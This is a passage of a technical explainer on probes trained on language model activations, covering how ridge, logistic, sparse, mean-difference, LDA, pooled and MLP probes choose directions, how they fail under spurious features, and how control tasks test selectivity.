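# Inductive biases and generalisation of probes for language model activations

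## What a probe is and what its score measures

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a labelled concept from the internal activations of a language model, leaving the language model unchanged. The concept might be the tense of a verb, the latitude of a city or the truth of a statement. If the probe predicts well on text outside its training data, researchers usually conclude that the language model represents the concept in some form. People also use probes to detect deception or misuse, for example. There are several kinds of probe, and two of them can fit the same training data perfectly while relying on different parts of the activations. They may then disagree on new text.

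Linear probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Alain and Bengio fitted a linear classifier to each layer of an image network and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at many locations.

### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, this vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between tokens,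 so the vector at "Angeles" can come to carry information about Los Angeles. Feed-forward layers work on each token separately.

Write h for the residual stream at one token. Leaving aside a normalisation step and a constant, a feed-forward layer computes

a = σ(W h + b)

and then adds V a to h. Here W, b and V are learned weights, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. Each coordinate of a is a neuron. Its value multiplies one fixed column of V, so a neuron always pushes the stream along the same line, by an amount that depends on the text. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

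"Activation" below means the whole vector at one token and one layer. A probe can take either the residual stream or the neurons as input, and the choice matters.

### One experiment, step by step

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, represents the locations of places. They collected 39,585 names of cities, lakes, buildings and other places, each with its latitude and longitude. They ran every name through the model and saved the residual stream at the name's last token in each layer. For each layer, this gives a table with one row per place and one column per dimension of the residual stream (4,096 in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest). They then fitted a linear probe to some of the rows, without using the language model again. The probe has one weight per column for latitude and another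 for longitude, and the fitting penalises large weights. They used the probe to predict the coordinates of the places they had held out. At 60% of the largest model's depth, it explained 91% of the variance in those coordinates.

Most of these steps involve a choice that can change the score. The fit improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, so a probe on an early layer would have scored lower. For news headlines, probing the activation at the full stop after the headline worked better than probing the one at its last word, perhaps because the model summarises the sentence there. Putting ten random tokens in front of a name made the predictions worse.

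A probe's labels need to be chosen carefully, because the probe can score well by detecting a different feature from the one intended. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for "is a politician". The probe can succeed by detecting people if the negative examples are random words, or by detecting anything political if they are the names of other people. Averaging the activations over a whole passage to get one vector per text causes a similar ambiguity, because a probe for French on these averages cannot distinguish a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs.

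### Coordinates, directions and superposition

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, which measures how far the activation extends along some direction. Whether it makes sense to look at single coordinates depends on where the activation comes from.

In theory, nothing in the architecture singles out one set of coordinates for the residual stream over a rotated set. Suppose we choose any rotation R, replace h with R h throughout, multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R, and replace every matrix W that reads from it with W R⁻¹. Each layer receives what it received before, because W R⁻¹ R h = W h, so the model's output stays the same although the coordinates have changed.

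This trick doesn't work for neurons because of the nonlinearity. Suppose σ keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, and two neurons receive the input (1, −1). The output is (1, 0). If we instead rotate the input anticlockwise by 45 degrees, apply σ and rotate back, the output is (1, −1). Neurons are said to form a privileged basis because applying σ in their coordinates gives a different result from applying it in others. Single neurons may therefore carry meaning, but this isn't guaranteed.

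In practice, the stream's coordinates are not perfectly interchangeable either. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 1,280 stream dimensions and found extreme values in 20 to 60 of them at a typical layer. When they trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, the extreme values vanished from the stream and the models performed just as well. They tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update of each weight separately. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) reviews a later training recipe that prevents extreme values, but it changes both the algorithm and the architecture, so it remains unclear how much Adam contributes to them. A probe that relies on single stream coordinates may be detecting a by-product of training.

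A further complication is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when several were often active together, but stored more, with some interference between them, when features were rarely active.

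Five such features can point in directions 72 degrees apart in a plane, with the first along the horizontal axis. At full strength, the first has a horizontal coordinate of 1, its two neighbours have 0.31 each, and the other two have −0.81 each. A horizontal coordinate of 0.31 could therefore come from either neighbour at full strength or from the first feature at 31% strength. The vertical coordinate distinguishes these cases if only one feature is active at a time. If both neighbours are active at full strength, their sum is (0.62, 0), exactly what the first feature would produce at 62% strength, so a linear probe for the first feature gives a false positive.

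How far this describes real language models is in dispute. Gurnee and colleagues found many early-layer neurons that respond to unrelated phrases, as superposition would lead one to expect. Several studies from 2026 are more optimistic about neurons:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a basis as the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned items.
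- Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in one model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a model on each pass, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

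Model size qualifies that last result. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9% allowance on 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

A neuron can have a clear job in the model's computation and still be a poor detector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe one that promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. If used to detect hacking, it would also fire on scripture. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the neurons they picked to detect harmful text usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

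### The scores

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts are about politics, and a probe flags 120 texts, 80 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are about politics, is 80/120, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of political texts that it flags, is 80/100, or 0.80. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.73. The probe's accuracy is 0.94, but this is less impressive than it sounds because a probe that never flags anything would reach 0.90.

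The balance of precision and recall can hint at what a probe has found. According to Gurnee and colleagues, high recall with low precision suggests either neurons with several unrelated roles or a concept broader than the label. High precision with low recall may suggest a narrower concept, such as French nouns when the label was French.

All of these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the probe flags a text, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. If three positive texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative texts score 0.7 and 0.3, the positive text scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.67. Adding 0.5 to every score does not change the AUROC, but a detector with its threshold at 0.5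 would now flag all five texts. A probe can therefore keep its AUROC on new data while its old threshold no longer separates positive texts from negative ones.

The usual measure for numerical targets is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for. It equals one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations from the target's mean. For example, if four cities are at latitudes 10, 20, 30 and 40 and a probe predicts 14, 18, 32 and 36, the squared errors add up to 40 and the squared deviations to 500, so R² is 0.92. Predicting the mean every time gives an R² of 0, and worse predictions give negative values. A probe that spaced the four cities correctly but placed them all 20 degrees too far north would have an R² of −2.2.

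### Four claims that a good score does not settle equally

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) documents that researchers have interpreted good scores in several ways, often without defining terms such as "quality" or "readability". It helps to separate four claims.

The most modest claim a probe can support is that the concept can be decoded from the activations. A held-out test provides most of the evidence for this, but the score also needs a baseline. A layer cannot add information about the input, but it can make existing information easier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph helps someone standing near the lion. A probe's score measures how easily the probe can use the information in the activations. The baseline should therefore be the same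 probe on simpler inputs, such as word vectors, or on an untrained copy of the model. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing can yield plausible findings even in random networks.

A stronger claim is that the model represents the concept in a particular layer, neuron or direction. If a probe succeeds there, that place is sufficient for decoding the concept. To show that the place is special, one has to train the same kind of probe on other layers and on the remaining coordinates, and find that they do worse. Even then, the probe may have built the concept from simpler features. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this objection to their own results. If the model had only a yes-or-no direction for each country, a linear probe could weight each direction by that country's latitude and place every city at the centre of its country. The geography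 would then be stored in the probe's weights. To test this, they held out whole countries from the probe's training data. In the largest model, the error more than doubled but stayed well below the error expected by chance, and the probe tended to get the held-out country's relative position right and its absolute position wrong. They call this weak evidence that the model itself represents space, which seems fair.

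Decoding a concept from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs with past-tense main verbs, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of the encoders still recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training pairs mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. In a related comparison on the full dataset, starting from random word vectors cut accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. The encoders were small and were not transformers, but the reasoning applies to any architecture. Evidence of use has to come from intervention, which means changing the activation along the probe's direction while the model runs. The output should change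 in the way expected for the concept, and by more than it does for a random direction. Decoding still has some bearing on use, as Belinkov cites work in which models relied more on a property when it was easier to extract.

The last claim is that the probe will work on new data, and this is where the type of probe matters most. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first tracking whether a statement is true and the second tracking its topic. In the training data, every true statement is about cities, at (1, 1), and every false one is about animals, at (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate and a probe that uses only the second both classify every training example correctly. But only the first correctly classifies a true statement about animals, at (1, −1).

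The training data give no reason to prefer either probe, so the choice depends on the inductive bias of the learning method, meaning whatever makes it prefer one solution among several that fit. A method that favours small weights on many coordinates would produce a third probe, which splits its weight evenly between truth and topic and gives the new statement a score of exactly zero. More examples of the same kind would not help to choose between these probes, and all three would score 100% on a held-out test from the same source. Telling them apart requires a test that includes true statements about animals or false ones about cities, where topic, the spurious feature, no longer matches the label.

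## How each kind of probe chooses its direction

A linear probe gives an activation x the score w·x + b, where the weight vector w sets the direction the probe reads and b is a constant. Training methods differ mainly in what they minimise, which determines the direction they choose when many would fit the training data.

Suppose there are n training examples, each with an activation of p coordinates and a label y. The label is a number if the target is numeric, such as a latitude, and +1 or −1 for a yes-or-no concept. Let X be the matrix with one activation per row. Assume we have subtracted the mean from every column of X and from y, which keeps b out of the formulas for now.

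### Ridge regression

Ridge regression chooses the w that minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the sum of squared errors, and the second is the sum of squared weights times a strength λ that the researcher sets. The solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares. This breaks down when there are more coordinates than examples, which is common in probing, because infinitely many choices of w then fit the training labels perfectly. As Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, explains, any positive λ singles out one solution, and as λ approaches zero this becomes the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. The solution is always a combination of the training activations, so a ridge probe ignores any direction in which those activations do not vary.

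Gurnee and Tegmark set λ for their map probes by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate λ, they predict every training example with a probe fitted to all the others, and they keep the λ with the smallest error.

Rotating the activations does not change a ridge probe's predictions. Suppose we replace every activation x with Rx, where R is a rotation. Rotations preserve dot products and lengths, so the weights Rw give each rotated example the same score that w gave the original, and they have the same penalty. Every candidate w therefore has a counterpart Rw with the same loss plus penalty, so if w was the best choice before the rotation, Rw is the best choice after it.

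We can use this freedom to pick coordinates in which the solution is easy to read. Rotate the activations onto their principal components, which are orthogonal directions ordered by how much variance each carries. The columns of X are now uncorrelated, so each weight depends only on its own column. Let z be one of these columns and d its length, which is the component's singular value (d² is n times the variance). Least squares gives the column the weight (z·y)/d², and ridge gives it (z·y)/(d² + λ). Ridge therefore multiplies the fit along this component by

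d² / (d² + λ)

With λ = 100, for example, ridge keeps 90% of the fit for a component with d² = 900 but only 20% for one with d² = 25. It therefore tends to fit the labels using directions in which the activations vary a lot, whether or not that variation is related to the concept.

Regression on principal components turns the same preference into a hard cut-off. It fits least squares to the k largest components and discards the rest, so the probe can't use a concept that the model stores in a low-variance direction. *Principal Component Projection Without Principal Component Analysis* (2016) describes ridge as a smooth version of this cut-off. The cut-off multiplies a component by 1 if d² is at least λ and by 0 otherwise, while ridge uses a multiplier that rises gradually from 0 towards 1 as d² grows and equals one half at d² = λ.

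### Logistic regression

For yes-or-no concepts, most researchers use logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−score)). With an L2 penalty, the same sum of squares as in ridge, it minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

An example contributes little if its score is large and has the right sign. No closed formula gives the solution, so a computer searches for it numerically, but setting the derivative to zero shows what the solution looks like:

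w = (1/nλ) Σ qᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

Here qᵢ is the probability that the fitted probe assigns to the wrong label for example i. The direction is thus a weighted sum of the positive activations minus a weighted sum of the negative ones, with the most weight on badly fitted examples. If λ is very large, all scores are close to zero and every qᵢ is close to one half. With classes of equal size, the direction then runs from the mean of the negative class to the mean of the positive class. If λ is very small and some direction separates the classes perfectly, only the examples nearest the boundary still affect the direction. The probe then approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the classes.

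A probe can usually separate its training classes perfectly. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found this in 152 of 168 combinations of six datasets and a model's 28 layers. Once the weights separate the classes perfectly, doubling them always lowers the loss, so without a penalty they would grow without limit.

An L1 penalty replaces the sum of squares with the sum of absolute values, λ(|w₁| + … + |wₚ|), and sets many weights to exactly zero. Linear regression with this penalty is called the lasso. A squared penalty pulls a weight towards zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, but an L1 penalty pulls with constant strength λ. A coordinate therefore gets a non-zero weight only if moving its weight away from zero would reduce the loss at a rate greater than λ. According to Hastie, ridge is based on the assumption that many variables matter and shrinks them all, while the lasso is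 based on the assumption that few matter and can shrink those less.

### Sparse probes and the choice of coordinates

A k-sparse probe minimises the logistic loss subject to w having at most k non-zero entries. Trying every set of k neurons is feasible for k = 1, but a layer with 16,384 neurons has 134 million pairs and over 700 billion triples. Gurnee and colleagues therefore use several shortcuts. The simplest ranks each neuron by the absolute difference between its mean activations in the two classes, keeps the top k and fits a logistic regression to those.

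Unlike ridge probes, sparse probes depend on the coordinates. Suppose one neuron carries the whole concept, so the weights (1, 0) are enough. If we rotate the activations by 45 degrees, the same direction becomes (0.71, 0.71). The sum of squared weights is still 1, but the sum of absolute values rises to 1.41, and a 1-sparse probe can no longer represent the direction.

This dependence is an advantage if the coordinates are meaningful. Ng (2004) proved in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that L1 logistic regression needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant coordinates. For any method unaffected by rotation, there are tasks where the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of coordinates, even though a single coordinate determines the label. In Ng's simulations with 100 training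 examples and one relevant coordinate, the error of L2 logistic regression rose towards 50% as the total number of coordinates increased to 1,000, while the error of L1 logistic regression stayed low.

The proof applies to concepts that line up with a coordinate. Such alignment is plausible for neurons, which form a privileged basis, but there is little reason to expect it in the residual stream. There, sparsity limits the directions a probe can choose and may bring no benefit.

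Standardising, or dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, also makes a probe depend on the choice of coordinates. Many researchers standardise activations before fitting a logistic probe, as *RAPTOR* does, and the resulting probe is no longer strictly invariant to rotation.

### Difference of means and linear discriminant analysis

The difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. Its direction is

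w = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations of the positive and negative examples, and the threshold usually lies halfway between them. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call it a mass-mean probe and argue that it can find the direction of a concept where logistic regression does not.

A small example illustrates their argument. Suppose a model represents the truth of a statement, t = ±1, along the first coordinate and an unrelated property, f = ±1, along the slanted direction (1.2, 1.6). The activation is then (t + 1.2f, 1.6f). Because f is equally common among true and false statements, it cancels out of the means, and the difference of means is (2, 0), exactly the direction of truth. But a probe using this direction gives the score 2t + 2.4f, which always has the sign of f, so it is right only half the time. The direction (4, −3) gives 4t + 4.8f − 4.8f = 4t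 and is always right. Logistic regression with a small penalty finds this direction, even though the model represents truth along (1, 0).

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) makes the same correction with a formula:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how activations vary around their class mean. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons other than the label. Equivalently, LDA rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction within each class, then takes the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark prove that, if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, LDA and logistic regression find the same direction given unlimited data. They multiply by the inverse only when the test data come from the same source as the training data, because the variation unrelated to the label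 may be different in other data.

The choice of method can matter a lot on real activations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares the three methods at predicting which side a model takes when its instructions conflict. At its best layer, the difference of means reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of the two classes' accuracies) of 0.81, logistic regression 0.92 and LDA 0.97. The three directions were also distinct. The paper calls the probes equivalent for classification, which seems inconsistent with these accuracies.

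LDA's weakness is that Σ is hard to estimate. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, Σ has 8.4 million distinct entries, and its estimate has no inverse when there are fewer examples than coordinates. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) used 643,000 training examples for its smallest model. The alternative to using that many examples is shrinkage, which blends the estimate of Σ with a simpler matrix, such as a multiple of the identity.

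Ridge regression turns out to do exactly this. If the classes are of equal size, the covariance of all the activations together is Σ plus a multiple of m mᵀ, where m = μ₊ − μ₋. The extra term changes the length of the ridge solution but not its direction, which is that of

(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

if λ multiplies the penalty on the mean squared error instead of the sum. A λ close to zero gives the LDA direction. A very large λ swamps Σ and gives the difference of means. Ridge probes therefore cover the whole range between the two.

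### A spurious feature, worked through

Suppose a concept c is +1 or −1 equally often, and a spurious sign s agrees with it in 90% of training cases. The activation has two coordinates:

x₁ = 0.5c + noise of variance 0.01
x₂ = 2s

The concept is faint but reliable, and the spurious sign is loud. In the training data, the average of x₁² is 0.26, that of x₂² is 4 and that of x₁x₂ is 0.8. The averages of x₁c and x₂c are 0.5 and 1.6. Ridge regression on the mean squared error therefore solves

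(0.26 + λ)w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 0.5
0.8w₁ + (4 + λ)w₂ = 1.6

With λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.35 and 0.29, so the prediction is about 0.17c + 0.59s. If s is always the opposite of c in new data, the prediction has the wrong sign. The table gives the result for each probe, leaving out the noise.

| Probe | Score | When s reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 0.5 | 0.17c + 0.59s | wrong |
| Ridge, λ = 0.001 | 0.89c + 0.09s | right |
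| Ridge, λ = 0.5, standardised coordinates | 0.51c + 0.26s | right |
| Lasso, λ = 0.5 | 0.68s | wrong |
| Regression on the first principal component | 0.04c + 0.78s | wrong |
| Difference of means | 0.5c + 6.4s | wrong |
| LDA | 50c + 4.4s | right |
| 1-sparse, chosen by raw mean difference | 0.80s | wrong |
| 1-sparse, chosen by standardised difference | 0.96c | right |

The strong ridge penalty favours s because the probe can use s with a smaller weight. Raising the prediction by 1 through x₂ takes a weight of 0.5, which incurs a penalty of 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125. Doing the same through x₁ takes a weight of 2 and incurs a penalty of 0.5 × 2² = 2, sixteen times as much. The first principal component lies almost along x₂ and has a variance of 4.16, while the second lies almost along x₁ and has a variance of 0.096. By the shrinkage formula, ridge with λ = 0.5 therefore keeps 89% of the fit along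 the first component but only 16% along the second. With λ = 0.001, it keeps about 99% of the fit even along the second. The probe starts to fail on reversed cases when λ exceeds about 0.11.

Sparsity alone does not help. The lasso drops x₁ and keeps x₂, for the same reason that ridge relies on x₂. The 1-sparse probe's choice depends on how it ranks the coordinates. Ranking by the raw difference between class means picks x₂, because the difference is 3.2 for x₂ and 1 for x₁. Dividing by the within-class standard deviation, which is 0.1 for x₁ and 1.2 for x₂, gives 10 for x₁ and 2.7 for x₂, so the probe picks x₁ instead. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, acknowledge this risk in their own probes, which rank the latents of a sparse autoencoder by raw difference. They kept the raw ranking because earlier work had found that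 normalising helped only when a probe used fewer than 32 latents, and theirs used 1,024.

LDA gets the right answer here only because s disagrees with c in 10% of the training cases, which makes x₂ vary within each class. If s agreed with c in 99% of cases, the LDA score would be about 50c + 49.5s, and the noise in x₁ would make LDA's predictions nearly random whenever s disagreed with c. At higher rates of agreement, it would give s more weight than c.

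The example puts the concept in the quieter coordinate. If the concept were in the loud coordinate and the spurious sign in the quiet one, a strong ridge penalty would reduce the probe's reliance on the spurious sign.

### Redundant neurons

Spreading weight over many coordinates let the probe use the spurious sign above, but it helps when several neurons carry the same concept. Suppose two neurons both equal c. Ridge on the mean squared error gives each the weight 1/(2 + λ). The split is even because the penalty is on the sum of squared weights, which is 0.5 for two weights of 0.5 and 1 for a single weight of 1. If one neuron stays at zero in new data, the score halves but keeps its sign.

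A 1-sparse probe keeps one neuron and drops the other, and the training data gives no basis for choosing between them. If the neuron it kept stops activating, the score is zero and the probe fails. The L1 penalty, which is based on the sum of the weights' absolute values, is the same for every split of a fixed total weight between the two neurons. Zou, in *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net*, lists highly correlated predictors among the situations in which the lasso may do badly. The elastic net adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty, so it still selects variables but tends to share weight among correlated ones.

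The same property makes sparse probes risky evidence about where a concept is, because the neuron a 1-sparse probe picks may be one of several near-copies.

### Tuning the penalty: RAPTOR

The ridge strength can decide which feature a probe relies on, yet researchers often leave it at a default. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* and Tyagi and Heimersheim both set the L2 penalty of their logistic probes to the default of a common software library, equivalent to λ = 1/n. Tyagi and Heimersheim did so to imitate a situation with too few positive examples to set any aside for tuning.

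Gao and colleagues measured the effect of tuning the strength of L2 regularisation, λ. Their method, RAPTOR (Ridge-Adaptive Logistic Probe), standardises the activations at a text's last token and fits a logistic regression for each of 100 values of λ, from 10,000/n down to 0.01/n. It keeps the λ with the best validation accuracy, then refits the probe on the training and validation data together. They ran it on every layer of six chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with six datasets covering sentiment, factual statements, hate speech and sarcasm.

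At the layer that did best in validation, RAPTOR's test accuracy averaged 86.6%. The same kind of probe with λ fixed at 1/n instead of tuned was 3.1 percentage points lower, and the difference of means was 4.0 points lower. Averaged over all layers, the gaps were 3.5 and 7.2 points. Most of the benefit came from the harder tasks. For statements about which country a city is in, all three probes averaged about 99% at their best layers. For hate speech, RAPTOR averaged 76% and the other two averaged 70%. RAPTOR roughly equalled xRFM, a nonlinear method that needs more computation and reached 86.4%.

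Gao and colleagues also tested how much a probe's direction depends on the particular examples used to fit it. They dropped a random 20% of the data, refitted the probe, repeated this 20 times and computed the cosine similarity between each pair of directions (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The median across 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for the fixed λ, or angles of about 26 and 36 degrees. The default penalty was probably too weak in many cases. The difference of means was even more stable on average, as expected, because it gives every example the same weight. All these figures overstate stability, because any two of the 20 runs shared about 80% of their data.

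To explain the results, they analyse an idealised case with Gaussian activations, in which labels depend on a single true direction, and in which the number of examples n and the number of coordinates p grow together in a fixed ratio. The learned weights then split into a part of length A along the true direction and a part of length B at right angles to it, which is noise. Given the strength of the signal, the probe's accuracy depends only on the ratio A/B. Two probes trained on separate samples have a cosine similarity of roughly

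A² / (A² + B²)

because their noise parts are nearly at right angles to each other. If A is three times B, for example, the similarity is 0.9. The penalty affects both accuracy and stability by changing A and B, and its effect need not be monotonic, so the best strength has to come from tuning.

The theory also predicts that, for a given penalty and signal, accuracy depends on n and p only through the ratio n/p. Gao and colleagues varied n in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and a predictor inspired by the theory tracked the observed accuracy with a median correlation of 0.90. This is limited evidence that the ratio matters, because p was fixed within each combination, so the effect of n/p can't be separated from the effect of the number of examples alone. The correlation is also the best over a range of penalties.

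A more important limitation is that the idealised activations vary equally in all directions, which leaves out the bias towards high-variance directions that caused the failure in the worked example. The experiments do not test for this failure either, because every accuracy is measured on test data from the same source as the training data. Choosing λ by validation accuracy can reduce reliance on a spurious feature only if the validation set contains cases where that feature does not match the concept. When several values of λ tie, RAPTOR keeps the largest.

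### Pooling over tokens

A text has one activation per token, so a probe that judges whole texts needs a rule for combining them. Write h₁ to h_T for the activations of a text with T tokens. A mean probe averages the token scores, which for a linear probe is the same as scoring the average activation:

(1/T) Σ w·hₜ

A max probe takes the highest token score, max(w·hₜ). An attention probe learns a second vector q, which decides how much each token counts, alongside the vector v that it reads:

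Σ aₜ (v·hₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σᵤ exp(q·hᵤ)

If q is zero, the attention probe weights every token equally and becomes a mean probe. If q is a very large multiple of v, the probe puts almost all the weight on the highest-scoring token and becomes a max probe.

Suppose one token in a 100-token text scores 10 and the other 99 score −1 each. The mean is −0.89, so a mean probe with its threshold at zero misses the text, while a max probe gives it 10. If q·hₜ is 5 higher at that token than at the others, an attention probe puts 60% of its weight there and gives the text 5.6. But max probes are prone to false alarms. If each token in a harmless 100-token text has an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, the probe has a 63% chance of flagging the text.

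*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) adds two compromises. One weights each token by the probe's own score, so it needs no separate q. The other averages scores over a sliding window and takes the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, the example text would score 0.1.

Pooling also affects which direction the probe learns. In a mean probe, every token in a text contributes equally to the weights. In a max probe trained on its token scores, only the top-scoring token of each text affects the next update, so early mistakes about which token matters can reinforce themselves.

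### A small neural network as a probe

All the probes so far read activations along fixed directions. A one-layer MLP probe can combine directions in a nonlinear way:

score = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Gurnee and Tegmark used a nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units, one for each row of W₁, to check whether it would find more geographic information than a ridge probe.

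Suppose two features, a and b, are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the concept is whether they agree. Both class means are at (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. No linear probe can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly. An MLP probe needs only two hidden units to classify all four, because ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1 equals 1 if the features agree and −1 if they don't.

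An MLP probe has no closed-form solution, and the function it learns depends on its starting weights, the length of training, and any penalty. According to Ng, if the starting weights favour no direction, rotating the activations does not affect the method, so it has no special tendency to find single neurons. With 4,096 coordinates and 256 hidden units, an MLP probe has more than a million weights, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe. This extra freedom means it can compute a concept that the language model never computed.

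## Control tasks and random features as tests of probe accuracy

The extra flexibility of an MLP probe also lets it memorise a label for each word. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that identified each word from its activation and stored a tag for it could appear to have found grammar in the model. Linear probes can do this too, though less easily.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. Its main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns one of 45 tags to every word in a sentence. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same tag frequencies as in the real data, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, every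 "dog" in the training and test sentences was labelled an adverb.

These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. It can still do well on test sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates the widespread use of transformers:

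| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained only 0.1 points on the real tags, and memorisation could explain that gain. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not make the MLP more selective. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the MLP was more accurate than the simplest probe (92.3% against 89.0%), but the MLP's selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang accepted that an MLP may be worth using in such cases.

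Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Linear probes tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned hardly anything about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang explain the second layer's higher selectivity by saying that word identity is harder to read from it, so a probe there has to rely on something else.

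A weakness of the measure is that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, because each word's identity determines its random tag and the activations contain that identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, even though other tests had suggested the probe was highly selective.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity to track when 12 concepts become decodable during a model's training. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a control task revealed a false positive. A nonlinear probe for the colours of objects had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82.4% of the time, but 88.2% of the time on the control task.

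This check works only if the random labels have some structure that the probe can learn. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels example by example, and average probe accuracy across 13 models fell to 33.2%, which is chance for three classes. But with such labels, any probe would score at chance on held-out examples, however much it could memorise, because nothing it learned in training would apply to them. Shuffling can expose leaks between training and test data, but it does not measure a probe's capacity. A better control assigns a random label to each value of a property the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position, giving all activations from the same place in a chain of reasoning the same random label.

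### Description length, information and evidence

Hewitt and Liang recommended choosing probes partly by their selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, argued that researchers do not need to choose probes this way if they measure both a probe's score and the effort needed to achieve it.

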